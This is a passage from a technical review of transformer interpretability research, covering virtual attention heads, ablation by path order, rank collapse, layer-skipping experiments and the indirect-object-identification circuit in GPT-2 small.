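
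Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. An induction head's OV matrix should copy tokens and its query-key matrix should match identical ones, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues when expressed in terms of tokens. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures. Elhage and colleagues argue that this check is not circular, even though strong key composition had drawn attention to these heads, because strong composition does not imply positive eigenvalues and there was no prior reason for the OV matrices to have them either.

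Models that keep position embeddings in the residual stream can also build induction heads through query composition. A first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and brings back its position, and a second head uses that position, shifted forward by one, in its query. The model in the ablation cannot do this because its residual stream contains no position embeddings.

In the "Dursley" example, the information that reaches the prediction moves only once, from "urs" to the second "D", so the ablation counts it as a term of order 1. Run 1 keeps the whole benefit because the frozen attention pattern already includes the previous-token head's effect on the keys. A run without virtual heads therefore still includes composition, and Elhage and colleagues stress that their result rules out an important role only for value composition.

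Variants of the procedure could isolate query or key composition. For example, an experimenter could make the second-layer heads compute their keys from the token embeddings alone and leave everything else unchanged. The rise in loss would show how much the model depends on key composition.

### What a small total can hide

The terms add up in the logits but not in the loss, so how much a term changes the loss depends on which others are already present. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the direct path gives them equal logits. The single heads together raise the correct token's logit by 3 relative to the other, and the virtual heads raise it by another 3. Adding the single heads reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.049, and adding the virtual heads then reduces it to 0.002. The single heads are credited with about 14 times as much loss reduction for the same logit contribution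 because they were added first.

The procedure always adds lower orders first, so it favours them whenever lower and higher orders support the same answer. The same runs can be used to check this. With the normalisation frozen too, subtracting the final stream of run 1 from that of run 2 isolates the virtual heads' contribution. Adding this contribution to the direct path, without the single heads, would show the virtual heads' effect when they are added first.

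The result is also the combined effect of all virtual heads, averaged over many tokens. If one virtual head raises a logit by as much as another lowers it, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though removing either alone would change it. Benefits on rare tokens barely affect the average. If the virtual heads reduced the loss by 2 nats on one token in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, the average reduction would be only 0.02 nats.

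The method could also exaggerate the effect, because setting an output to zero removes its average as well as the part that varies with the text. If the virtual heads raise the logits of common tokens by a constant amount, the measured effect includes the loss of that constant, even though a bias could supply it.

The parts of the model also adapted to each other during training. For instance, the direct path does not learn the plain bigram statistics, because the heads already predict some of them. The losses therefore measure what each order contributes in this trained model, not how well a model trained without virtual heads could do, since its other terms might make up for their absence.

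Frozen attention patterns cause a more serious problem in deeper models where, unlike in a two-layer model, a virtual head's output can help determine where a later head attends. When a run removes all terms of order 2 and above, the later head still attends to the right place because its pattern is frozen. The loss barely changes, even if the model could not have found that place without the virtual head.

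### An error in the composition diagram

After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in a library they had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. Working with an OV matrix's two narrow factors is much faster than working with the full matrix. The products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so eigenvalues can be computed from whichever product is smaller. The library wrongly used the same shortcut for the Frobenius norm, which can differ between AB and BA.

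A pair of 2 by 2 matrices shows the difference. Let A have a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let B have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Then AB is the zero matrix, which has norm 0, while BA equals A, which has norm 1. All eigenvalues of both products are zero.

For a virtual head, the correct calculation uses the norm of W_O2·W_V2·W_O1·W_V1. The bug would, for example, move W_O2 to the end and use the norm of W_V2·W_O1·W_V1·W_O2. This includes the extra factor W_V1·W_O2, which measures how far the first-layer head reads the directions that the second-layer head writes. No information travels that way, because the first layer runs before the second. A pair of heads could therefore have received a low score even if it formed a strong virtual head.

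For key composition, the error happened to favour the pair of heads that Elhage and colleagues were looking for. The faulty score also depended on whether the induction head's query drew on the same subspace as the data the previous-token head moved. An induction head needs this match to compare tokens, so its score was high, while the scores for other kinds of composition were much lower.

The corrected diagram shows more composition than the original. The previous-token head is as important as before, and the main addition is the link between two induction heads and the head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues do not list any important virtual heads among the additions, but the error weakens their original reason for ignoring virtual heads.

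It also casts doubt on the remark accompanying the diagram that most heads compose much less than random matrices do. But Wang's later measurements independently support the remark for value composition in GPT-2 small.

The ablation does not depend on the composition scores, because it compares losses from complete runs of the model. Elhage and colleagues also state that the bug affected only the one diagram. Since the correction, the ablation has therefore been the better evidence that virtual heads matter little in this model.

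### Deeper and pretrained models

Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to be more important in larger models. One reason is that the number of pairs of heads grows much faster than the number of heads as a model gets deeper. Another is that some jobs don't need a whole ordinary head, which has its own attention pattern and 64 dimensions for carrying information. Examples include checking earlier pronouns to tell whether a text is in the first, second or third person, and checking verbs to tell whether it is in the past or present tense. Virtual heads could do these jobs without the model dedicating a head to each.

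However, a virtual head's attention pattern and OV matrix can't be set freely. Both are products of matrices that belong to ordinary heads, and training also shapes those heads for other work. So even with many possible pairs of heads, it's possible that none suits a particular small task.

Nobody appears to have tested the expectation by repeating the order-by-order ablation on a deeper or pretrained language model, though researchers have tested paths by length in six-layer networks. TransformerLens includes attention-only models with three and four layers. A first test on a four-layer model would take little compute, since it would need only the recording run and four runs with frozen patterns.

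Most pretrained models are harder to test because they have MLP layers, and the proof requires every layer to be linear once the attention patterns are frozen. An experimenter could hold the MLP outputs at their recorded values, but those values already include the effects of earlier heads, both ordinary and virtual. Recomputing the MLP outputs in each run would avoid this, but in the early runs the MLP layers would receive streams missing most of their usual content, unlike anything they received in training. Their response also could not be divided neatly by order.

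*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses a related method called "pattern-preserving ablation". It also records the attention patterns in one run and reuses them in another, but the second run removes chosen heads instead of the terms of a chosen order. Like any ablation of whole heads, it can't separate a head's own term from the virtual heads that pass through it. Removing the same heads without preserving the patterns gave similar results, so letting later queries and keys respond to the removal seems to have made little difference for those heads.

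## Counting the paths in six-layer networks and testing them by length

Virtual heads had little effect in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, but no chain in that model can be longer than two heads. Deeper models have longer chains and far more of them, so if long chains matter anywhere, they should matter there.

### The number of paths of each order

To build a path of order k through a model with L layers of H heads, choose the k layers where the path goes through a head, then choose one of the H heads in each of those layers. The path skips the remaining layers. There are therefore

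C(L,k) · H^k

paths of order k, where C(L,k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of L. The total is simpler still. At each layer a path has H + 1 options, the H heads and the skip, so a model has (1 + H)^L paths in all. For two layers of 12 heads, that is 169 paths.

Dong and colleagues tested paths by length in networks with six layers and either two or three heads per layer:

| Order | Paths with 2 heads per layer | Paths with 3 heads per layer |
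|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 60 | 135 |
| 3 | 160 | 540 |
| 4 | 240 | 1,215 |
| 5 | 192 | 1,458 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 |
| All | 729 | 4,096 |

GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 single heads, 66 × 144 = 9,504 pairs and 220 × 1,728 = 380,160 triples. In total, it has 13^12, or about 2.3 × 10^13, paths. A model with 96 layers of 96 heads, the shape of GPT-3, has 9,216 heads and about 42 million pairs.

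Most of these paths are long. A path picked at random skips any given layer with probability 1/(H + 1), so its average order is L·H/(H + 1). For GPT-2 small, that is about 11 out of a maximum of 12. About 94% of its paths go through at least ten heads. The direct path, the single heads and the pairs together make up about four in every ten billion paths.

These counts cover attention only. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) extends the idea to networks with nonlinear layers, where the expansion is no longer exact. The network becomes a sum of polynomial terms plus a remainder, which can be computed but whose size has to be determined empirically. The expansion is also not unique, and the number of paths grows faster than exponentially with depth.

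### Why so many paths add so little freedom

All 2.3 × 10^13 paths are products of the same 144 attention patterns and the same 144 OV matrices, so they are not independent extra heads. Each head lies on one in thirteen of all paths and belongs to 132 pairs. Training can't adjust one pair without changing at least one of its two heads, which also changes that head's own term and the 131 other pairs it belongs to.

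A small example shows how tightly the virtual heads constrain one another. Suppose every OV matrix is a single number, with values 2 and 5 for the two first-layer heads and 3 and 4 for the two second-layer heads. The four virtual heads are then the products 6, 15, 8 and 20. Any three of these determine the fourth, because 6 × 20 must equal 15 × 8. With real matrices the constraints are more complicated, but they also arise because the virtual heads share factors.

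In GPT-2 small, each head's value and output matrices hold 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 weights, or about 14 million across all 144 heads. If each of the 9,504 pairs of heads had its own matrices of this size, they would hold about 934 million weights.

The count even depends on how one divides the model into heads. One can rewrite a 64-dimensional head as two 32-dimensional heads that share its attention pattern, without changing what the model computes. Splitting every head this way quadruples the number of pairs.

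### Testing one length at a time

Dong and colleagues wanted to know which path lengths account for a trained network's ability to solve a task. They trained attention networks with skip connections on three small tasks, then evaluated paths of a single length in isolation.

| Task | Network | Accuracy from paths of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise a random binary label for each token of 500 English sentences | 6 layers, 2 heads per layer, width 250 | above 0.8 |
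| Sort 8 letters drawn from an alphabet of 10 | 6 layers, 2 heads per layer, width 48 | above 0.6 |
| Say which of 10 random points in a square lie on their convex hull | 6 layers, 3 heads per layer, width 84 | above 0.65 |

(The convex hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points.)

Dong and colleagues trained the whole network as usual. They then drew a random set of paths of one length and computed each path's term separately by applying the product of its attention patterns and OV matrices to the input. They summed these terms, normalised the result and used it alone to predict the labels. They repeated this five times for each of several set sizes.

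Accuracy fell steadily as the paths got longer, and the longest did little better than guessing. The direct path was no use either, presumably because it carries no information from other positions. Dong and colleagues saw the same decline in networks of other sizes and concluded that a transformer relies "almost exclusively on short paths".

Single heads scored well above chance on two of the three tasks. They reached 0.8 on the memorisation task, where guessing gets half of the random binary labels right, and 0.6 on the sorting task, where a random ordering of eight letters puts only about one in eight in the right place. Their 0.65 on the hull task is a weaker result. On average about six of ten random points in a square lie on the hull, so always answering "on the hull" would score about 0.6. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that short and long paths differ less on this task, though they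 also point out that the long paths' accuracy varied much more between repetitions.

### What a path can do only in company

A path with poor accuracy in isolation can still be useful in the network. Suppose the right answer is always +1 or −1, and the short paths together output the right answer plus an error. The error is +2 on one fifth of the inputs, −2 on another fifth and zero on the rest, regardless of the answer. The sign of the short paths' output is then right 80% of the time. If the long paths output exactly the opposite of the error, they do no better than chance alone, at 50%, but adding them to the short paths raises accuracy from 80% to 100%.

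The isolation test would call these long paths worthless. An order-by-order ablation would reveal their value, but Dong and colleagues don't report one.

Sampling also makes the comparison harder to interpret. In a network with two heads per layer, sampling ten paths of each order would include ten of the 12 single heads but only ten of the 240 paths of order 4. If the useful signal is spread thinly over all 240, a small sample could miss most of it. The test also normalises the sum, so it shows what the sampled paths encode but not how much they contribute. A long path with an accurate output would score well even if that output were tiny.

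Sorting eight letters and finding a convex hull both require comparing tokens, which attention patterns can do without value composition. Memorising random labels has no structure that a chain of heads could exploit. None of these tasks obviously requires moving information twice, so weak results for virtual heads are not surprising. A fairer test would include at least one task that requires two such moves.

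### Rank collapse

Dong and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect long paths to do badly. They proved a theorem about attention networks without skip connections, in which each layer passes on only the output of its heads, so every path goes through a head in every layer.

Write the token vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and let res(X) be what is left after subtracting the closest matrix whose rows are all identical. Its size measures how much the tokens differ. For a network with L layers of H heads, and ignoring MLP layers, the theorem states that

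‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4βH/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L)

Here d is the dimension of the queries and keys, and β is an upper limit on the size of the heads' weight matrices. Size, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the product of two standard matrix norms.

The exponent 3^L can make the limit shrink very quickly with depth. If the first bracket equals 1 and the tokens initially differ by 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. Dong and colleagues call this convergence doubly exponential because each layer cubes the limit, whereas ordinary exponential decay would shrink it by the same factor at every layer. They call the result rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. The formula guarantees collapse only when the weights and the initial differences are small enough, but collapse happened much more widely in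 their experiments.

The cube comes from the softmax. Each token vector is the sum of a part that all tokens share and a small difference R. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax's output, so only a term containing R twice can make one position's attention pattern differ from another's. When the differences are small, all positions attend in almost the same way and receive almost the same mixture of values. The values in that mixture also differ only by R, which supplies the third factor.

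Dong and colleagues checked this on three pretrained transformers, BERT, Albert and XLNet, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. With the skip connections removed, the token vectors quickly became alike in all three. The MLP layers did not seem to slow this down, although in theory they can. Dong and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from that result, because removing the skip connections also gives the MLP layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

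### Long chains in a network with skip connections

Dong and colleagues infer from this theorem that a network with skip connections must rely on its short paths, since the long ones collapse. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the theorem's rate does not carry over to the term for a long path in such a network. The cubing happens because each layer computes its attention patterns from the output of the layer before, in which the tokens have already become more alike. With skip connections, every head computes its pattern from the whole residual stream, which still contains the original embeddings and the output of all the shorter paths, so the patterns along a long path need not become alike.

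A slower kind of blurring does carry over. Each attention pattern averages the vectors it receives, so it can reduce the differences between them but never widen their range, as in the chain of previous-token heads. This blurring isn't inevitable either, because a chain can stay sharp if its heads are sharp. For example, twelve heads that each put all their attention on the previous token would form a chain that looks exactly twelve tokens back, with no blurring except at the start of the text.

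A long chain can also lose its signal as it passes from one OV matrix to the next. Wang found that most pairs of heads in GPT-2 small overlap less for their values than expected by chance, so each extra link makes this loss more likely.

Many small terms can still have a large sum. Suppose that in GPT-2 small each head on a path multiplies the size of the signal by 0.1 (an invented figure), starting from 1 for the direct path. If the terms of each order point in unrelated directions, the size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so the single heads contribute 1.2 in total, the pairs about 1.0 and the triples about 0.6. If all the terms of an order point the same way instead, the totals are 14, 95 and 380. The actual totals must lie somewhere in between, and neither the theorem nor the count of paths is enough to determine where.

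Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role in preventing rank collapse, because it only rescales the vectors and cannot increase the rank, but *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) cites a later proof that it can help to prevent or mitigate collapse. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) discusses evidence that without normalisation, collapse can occur even with skip connections, and that multiplying each layer's output by 1/√L before adding it to the residual stream counteracts this. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes an attention mechanism with an additional hidden state that mitigates collapse without any skip connections. Rank collapse therefore affects standard attention layers stacked in a particular way, not every long chain of heads.

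### Deleting compositions in language models

The idea that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks has spread well beyond these small tasks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), for instance, uses it to introduce the path expansion. The idea comes from a 2016 study of residual networks by Veit, Wilber and Belongie. But nobody appears to have repeated the test by path length on a language model. The closest experiments change whole layers instead of isolating paths.

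Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, ran groups of consecutive layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel. The layers in a group all read the same input and their outputs are summed, so no layer can use the output of another in its group. This removes every composition within the group but leaves all the individual heads in place. A group of m layers with H heads each normally has (1 + H)^m attention paths, but only 1 + mH when run in parallel.

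The unmodified model has a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 6.2. Running ten consecutive layers in the second half of the model as one group raises it to 9.3, and running layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs raises it to 9.1. Groups of three did worse than pairs.

Llama 2 7B has 32 heads per layer, so the 13 parallel pairs leave only about one in 10^16 of its attention paths. The model still works, which shows how little the raw count means. Calvo González and colleagues, who were looking for ways to run models faster, regard the loss in quality as minor. It is less minor as a measure of composition, because the rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 9.3 is an increase of 0.41 nats in loss, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a third.

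It is impossible to say how much of that damage comes from virtual heads, because running layers in parallel also removes query and key composition and everything that passes through the MLP layers. It also gives later layers an input they were not trained on.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at where in a model the compositions occur. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten mathematics problems, and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed them much less than skipping one in the first half. They also skipped layers only for the tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. In that test, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

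When a virtual head moves information through an intermediate token, its first head writes at that token and its second head carries the result to a later one. If skipping the late layers at earlier tokens changes almost nothing at later tokens, then virtual heads whose first head is in the second half of the layers must contribute little on these problems. Their second head is also in the second half, and such pairs make up about a quarter of all pairs in an 80-layer model. The other three quarters could still contribute, since late heads can carry onward what early heads wrote.

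Csordás and colleagues also removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. Strong effects were rare, and the layers involved were not always close together. This fits a model with a few important compositions among many unimportant ones. However, the method can't distinguish virtual heads from other kinds of composition. Csordás and colleagues say it can detect induction heads, for example, which depend on key composition.

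### Shallow networks or similar layers?

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) give a newer argument for the ensemble view that starts from the loss. They distinguish between layers that build on each other's results, layers that take small steps along a smooth route, and layers that make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel. They find that the third description fits most layers in language models best.

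In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turn the residual stream by similarly small angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models, these angles shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Liu and colleagues also fitted about 200 published training results and found that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls approximately in inverse proportion to depth. Averaging across layers can produce this decline, but so can layers that each take a small step along a smooth path. They favour averaging because the updates of neighbouring layers are only weakly correlated and because small networks they trained for comparison behaved similarly.

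If most middle layers do much the same job, there is less for a chain of heads to do. But Liu and colleagues describe an ensemble of layers, not of paths, and they don't measure virtual heads or path lengths. They also find that the first and last layers, unlike the middle ones, show large changes whatever the model's depth, so some composition could be concentrated there.

Similarity between layers is also easy to over-interpret. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) define a number between 1 and L that is low when the residual stream changes little from layer to layer. Each layer adds to the existing stream, so neighbouring states are bound to be similar. Even if all layers wrote unrelated information, the measure would be 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Gahtan and colleagues found that fifteen of the sixteen language models they tested fall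 below even this value, largely because the layers' updates are correlated, but they stress that this is not evidence of unused depth.

### A growing residual stream

Virtual heads may also be weak for a reason unrelated to rank collapse. The norm of the residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, and normalisation then shrinks the share of anything written early.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L. The typical length is therefore about √L, so a new layer must write a vector of about that length to have a comparable effect. After 16 layers, an output of length 1 is about a quarter as long as the residual stream.

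The growth can be faster in trained models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, which multiplies it by about 3.7 over 30 layers. Csordás and colleagues also found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. One possible explanation is that a layer receives only the normalised stream, so it can't easily compute how large a vector it would need to write to cancel an old one, whereas it can outweigh the old one just by writing a larger output.

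A later head reads the stream after normalisation, so it receives a first-layer head's output at a reduced scale. This could make composition more local and, more speculatively, effectively remove large numbers of virtual heads. In a 48-layer model, 62% of pairs of heads are more than ten layers apart.

At the rate seen in GPT-2 XL, however, the effect is moderate. Ten layers of growth reduce an output's share by about a third, and growth from the first layer to the last reduces it to about an eighth. A later head can partly compensate by reading the relevant directions with larger weights. Growth also doesn't explain why long paths should be weaker than short ones. The reduction depends on how early a path starts, so a first-layer head's direct contribution to the logits is reduced as much as a chain of any length that begins with that head.

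Measurements of layer inputs show strong dilution. Alibaba's Qwen Team, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), split the input of every attention and MLP layer in a 20-layer model into the shares supplied by each earlier layer. Most of the model's attention layers are recurrent. With an ordinary residual stream, the first attention layer supplied 2.0% of the input to the attention layer at position 15, compared with about 3% if all 30 earlier contributors had supplied equal shares. The first MLP layer supplied 13.9% of an input at position 2, but only 0.8% at position 15.

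The Qwen Team then trained the same model with four parallel residual streams and learned gates that control what each layer reads from them. One stream came to hold mainly the first layer's output, with few later additions to dilute it. The first attention layer's share at position 15 rose from 2.0% to 13.8%, and the first MLP layer's from 0.8% to 5.8%. In larger models, the new design also lowered the training loss from 1.617 to 1.590, but it strengthened connections between adjacent layers too, so the improvement can't be attributed to long-range connections alone. Still, the trained model used early outputs at long range once the architecture could preserve them, which suggests that an ordinary residual stream suppresses some connections that would otherwise be useful.

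## Finding the unrepeated name in a toy model and in GPT-2 small

Skipping whole layers shows that a model depends on some of its compositions, but it doesn't show which heads take part or what information they pass on. To find out, researchers need a task where they know which information determines the answer and where in the input it appears. They have often used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

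Both names occur earlier in the sentence, so copying a name isn't enough. The model also has to detect that "John" has occurred twice. The second "John" is a natural place to do this, because a head there can attend to an earlier copy of its own token. But the model makes its prediction at the last word, "to", so a later head has to move the result there, making two moves in total, as in a virtual head.

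### A model with exactly one virtual head

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models on a simplified version of the task. Each sequence has six tokens: a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, a separator, and the other name, which the model has to predict at the separator. With six names, there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible sequences. Every training batch contained all 60, so the results show how a model solves sequences it was trained on and don't test whether it could handle new ones.

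One of these models has two layers with one head each and an eight-dimensional residual stream. It has no MLP layers or layer normalisation, so its expansion has four terms: the direct path, two single heads and one virtual head.

The attention patterns suggest that the virtual head lets information about the first two names reach the separator through the repeated name. At the repeated name, the first-layer head attends differently depending on which of the two names is repeated. At the separator, the second-layer head attends mainly to the repeated name, where it can read what the first-layer head wrote.

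Adhikari tested each kind of composition by subtracting the first layer's output from just one of the second-layer head's inputs. In the query test, for example, the head computed its queries from the embeddings alone, while its keys and values still came from the full residual stream. In every test, the first layer still contributed directly to the logits.

| Input that lost the first layer's output | Drop in accuracy | Sequences still correct, out of 60 |
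|---|---|---|
| Query | about 100% | 0 |
| Value | 93.33% | 4 |
| Key | 26.67% | 44 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the intact model gets all 60 sequences right. The drops then correspond to exactly 60, 56 and 16 sequences, which supports the assumption.

The value test removes a virtual head unusually cleanly. A head's attention pattern doesn't depend on its values, so the subtraction leaves both heads' patterns unchanged. It removes only the term (A2·A1) ⊗ (W_OV2·W_OV1) and any constant the first layer adds.

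Four correct answers out of 60 is far worse than chance. Guessing between the two names in the sequence would give about 30, and guessing among all six names about 10. The remaining three terms therefore favor a wrong name, probably because the second-layer head still attends mainly to the repeated name. Without the first layer's output, the head can copy only that name's embedding, which would promote the name the model should avoid. Adhikari does not report which wrong names the model chose, so this explanation remains a guess.

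The 93.33% drop means that on 56 of the 60 sequences, the virtual head's contribution is large enough to change the answer. It does not measure the head's share of the work. Suppose, using invented figures, that the other terms put the wrong name ahead by 2 logits and the virtual head favours the right one by 5. The full model then answers correctly by a margin of 3, and removing the virtual head makes it answer wrongly. A virtual head that favoured the right name by 50 would produce the same drop, because accuracy depends only on which name scores higher. The three drops also add up to 220%, so they cannot be shares of a whole.

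Adhikari's two abstracts describe this result differently. The 2025 abstract attributes the two-layer model's success to "query-value interactions", which matches the ablations. The abstract of the published version, Adhikari (2026), says that the model composes information "primarily through query-key interactions". But the body of the published version reports the same three drops and still concludes that the model relies heavily on query and value composition. Judged by accuracy, the value route matters much more than the key route.

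The task doesn't require a virtual head. A model with one layer and two heads also gets every sequence right, although its heads have no earlier layer to compose with. One head attends about equally to the first two names and adds both to the output. The other writes roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one, so the incorrect name cancels in the sum, leaving the correct one. A one-layer model with a single head fails, giving each of the two names a probability of about 50%.

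In principle, the two-layer model could have used the same solution, with its two heads writing to separate halves of the residual stream. Adhikari suggests that training finds a composed solution more easily than two separate subspaces, but did not study how the solution develops during training.

This virtual head matters far more than those in the two-layer language model of Elhage and colleagues. But the toy model learns only one task and has only two heads, so no other pair could take over. The result shows that training can build a strong virtual head, but not that it usually does so in a model that must predict ordinary text.

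### The chain in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, which had learned it only as a by-product of predicting text. They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Over 100,000 sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

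They attribute most of this performance to a circuit of 26 heads. Head 3.0 is head 0 of layer 3, with both numbers starting from zero. The part that matters here has three steps:

1. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token just after it. All four write their output at the second "John".
2. At the last token, the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and copy information from there. (The S stands for the subject, John.)
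3. The name-mover heads read the result in their queries, which steers their attention away from "John" and towards "Mary", the name they then copy to the output.

The first two steps form the virtual heads. On average, the S-inhibition heads put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". If a duplicate-token head at the second "John" puts all its attention on the first, the virtual head's attention from the last token to the first "John" through the second is 0.51. The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John" directly.

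### Which heads feed the values

Wang and colleagues traced these connections with path patching, which replaces what one component sends to a chosen input of another. They first ran the model on the original sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then ran the original sentence again, holding every head at its original output except one sending head, which they gave its output from the sentence with unrelated names. They recorded the resulting values in the S-inhibition heads. Finally, they ran the original sentence with those values inserted, let all later layers recompute, and measured the logit difference.

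They tested every possible sending head at the second "John" for its effect through the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads. The values mattered most, and the queries showed no significant direct effect. Only heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 significantly lowered the logit difference when patched into the values. The evidence for the value edges in the chain therefore includes a direct test as well as attention patterns.

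Wang and colleagues patched each sending head into the values of all four S-inhibition heads together, so the result does not show how the effect divides among the 16 pairs of sending and S-inhibition heads. Any of these pairs could form a virtual head.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, but through the keys they push the logit difference the other way. Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, help through the keys. Their attention is less focused, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they strengthen the signal from the other four.

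The study shows the size of each value edge only in a chart, but its tests of the whole circuit give figures for the heads involved. In those tests, Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. They first removed every head outside the circuit, then a whole class within it, and then put back one head of that class:

| Class removed | Logit difference without the class | Logit difference with one head put back |
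|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | 0.60 | 1.90 with 0.1; 1.66 with 0.10; 1.05 with 3.0 |
| Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 0.97 | 2.12 with 5.5; 1.46 with 6.9 |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | 0.24 | 1.01 with 8.10; 0.92 with 7.9; 0.86 with 8.6; 0.43 with 7.3 |

Removing either the duplicate-token heads or the induction heads does serious damage, so neither class is just a backup for the other. But these figures include the effect of everything a head does. Head 0.10 restores almost as much as head 0.1, even though it is not among the four that significantly affect the values. The table therefore shows how much the circuit depends on these heads, but it doesn't isolate any virtual head's contribution.

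*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later study, supports part of the chain with a different method. It splits weight matrices into many small components and estimates which matter. It identifies 8.6 as the head that takes the output of 3.0 and 5.5. At the second "John", the strongest contributors in 8.6's value matrix include two components that respond to names, and more strongly to second names and pronouns.

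### What the chain carries

The S-inhibition heads could reduce attention to "John" by passing on the name itself or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by taking the heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserting them into the original run. Replacing all the names with random ones, for example, changes the name signal but keeps the position signal. Swapping the first two names keeps the same repeated name but changes where it first occurs.

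| Name signal | Logit difference with original position signal | Logit difference with inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these six results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·N

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. N is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted signal. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later adopted this formula as its causal model of the task, without the random-name condition.

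Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads to see where the signals come from. Using outputs from sentences with an altered position signal caused a drop at least 88% as large as the one from replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs. When the outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the drop was less than 8% as large.

The second "John" already contains the name, so an S-inhibition head that attends there can copy the name in one step. The position signal takes two steps, because an earlier head must first bring in information about where the first "John" was. In the fitted formula, the position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal.

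The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two Johns. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance, the logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57. GPT-2's residual stream contains position embeddings, unlike that of Elhage and colleagues' models, so a chain of heads can carry such a signal.

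Wang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicate-token heads' OV matrices copy position embeddings, or work out how the induction heads produce a position signal. In this circuit, other heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer, not as a prediction of the next token.

The model's errors also suggest that it relies on detecting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. The model then wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John reduced the errors to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

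### Two dimensions out of 64

If the chain passes on little more than a pointer, it shouldn't need all 64 dimensions of a head. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the dimensions it uses by applying the singular value decomposition to each head's matrices. This splits an OV matrix into a sum of 64 components:

W_OV = Σ s_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

Component i measures how much of the direction v_i is present in its input, scales the result by s_i, and writes it along the direction u_i. A component can therefore write to only one line in the residual stream. Chaining component i of one head with component j of a later head gives

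(s_j · u_j · v_jᵀ) · (s_i · u_i · v_iᵀ) = s_j · s_i · (v_j·u_i) · u_j · v_iᵀ

where the letters with index j belong to the later head. The result is again a single component. Whether anything passes depends on one number, v_j·u_i, the cosine of the angle between the direction that the first component writes and the direction that the second one reads. For two such components, the overlap score of Elhage and colleagues is simply the size of this cosine.

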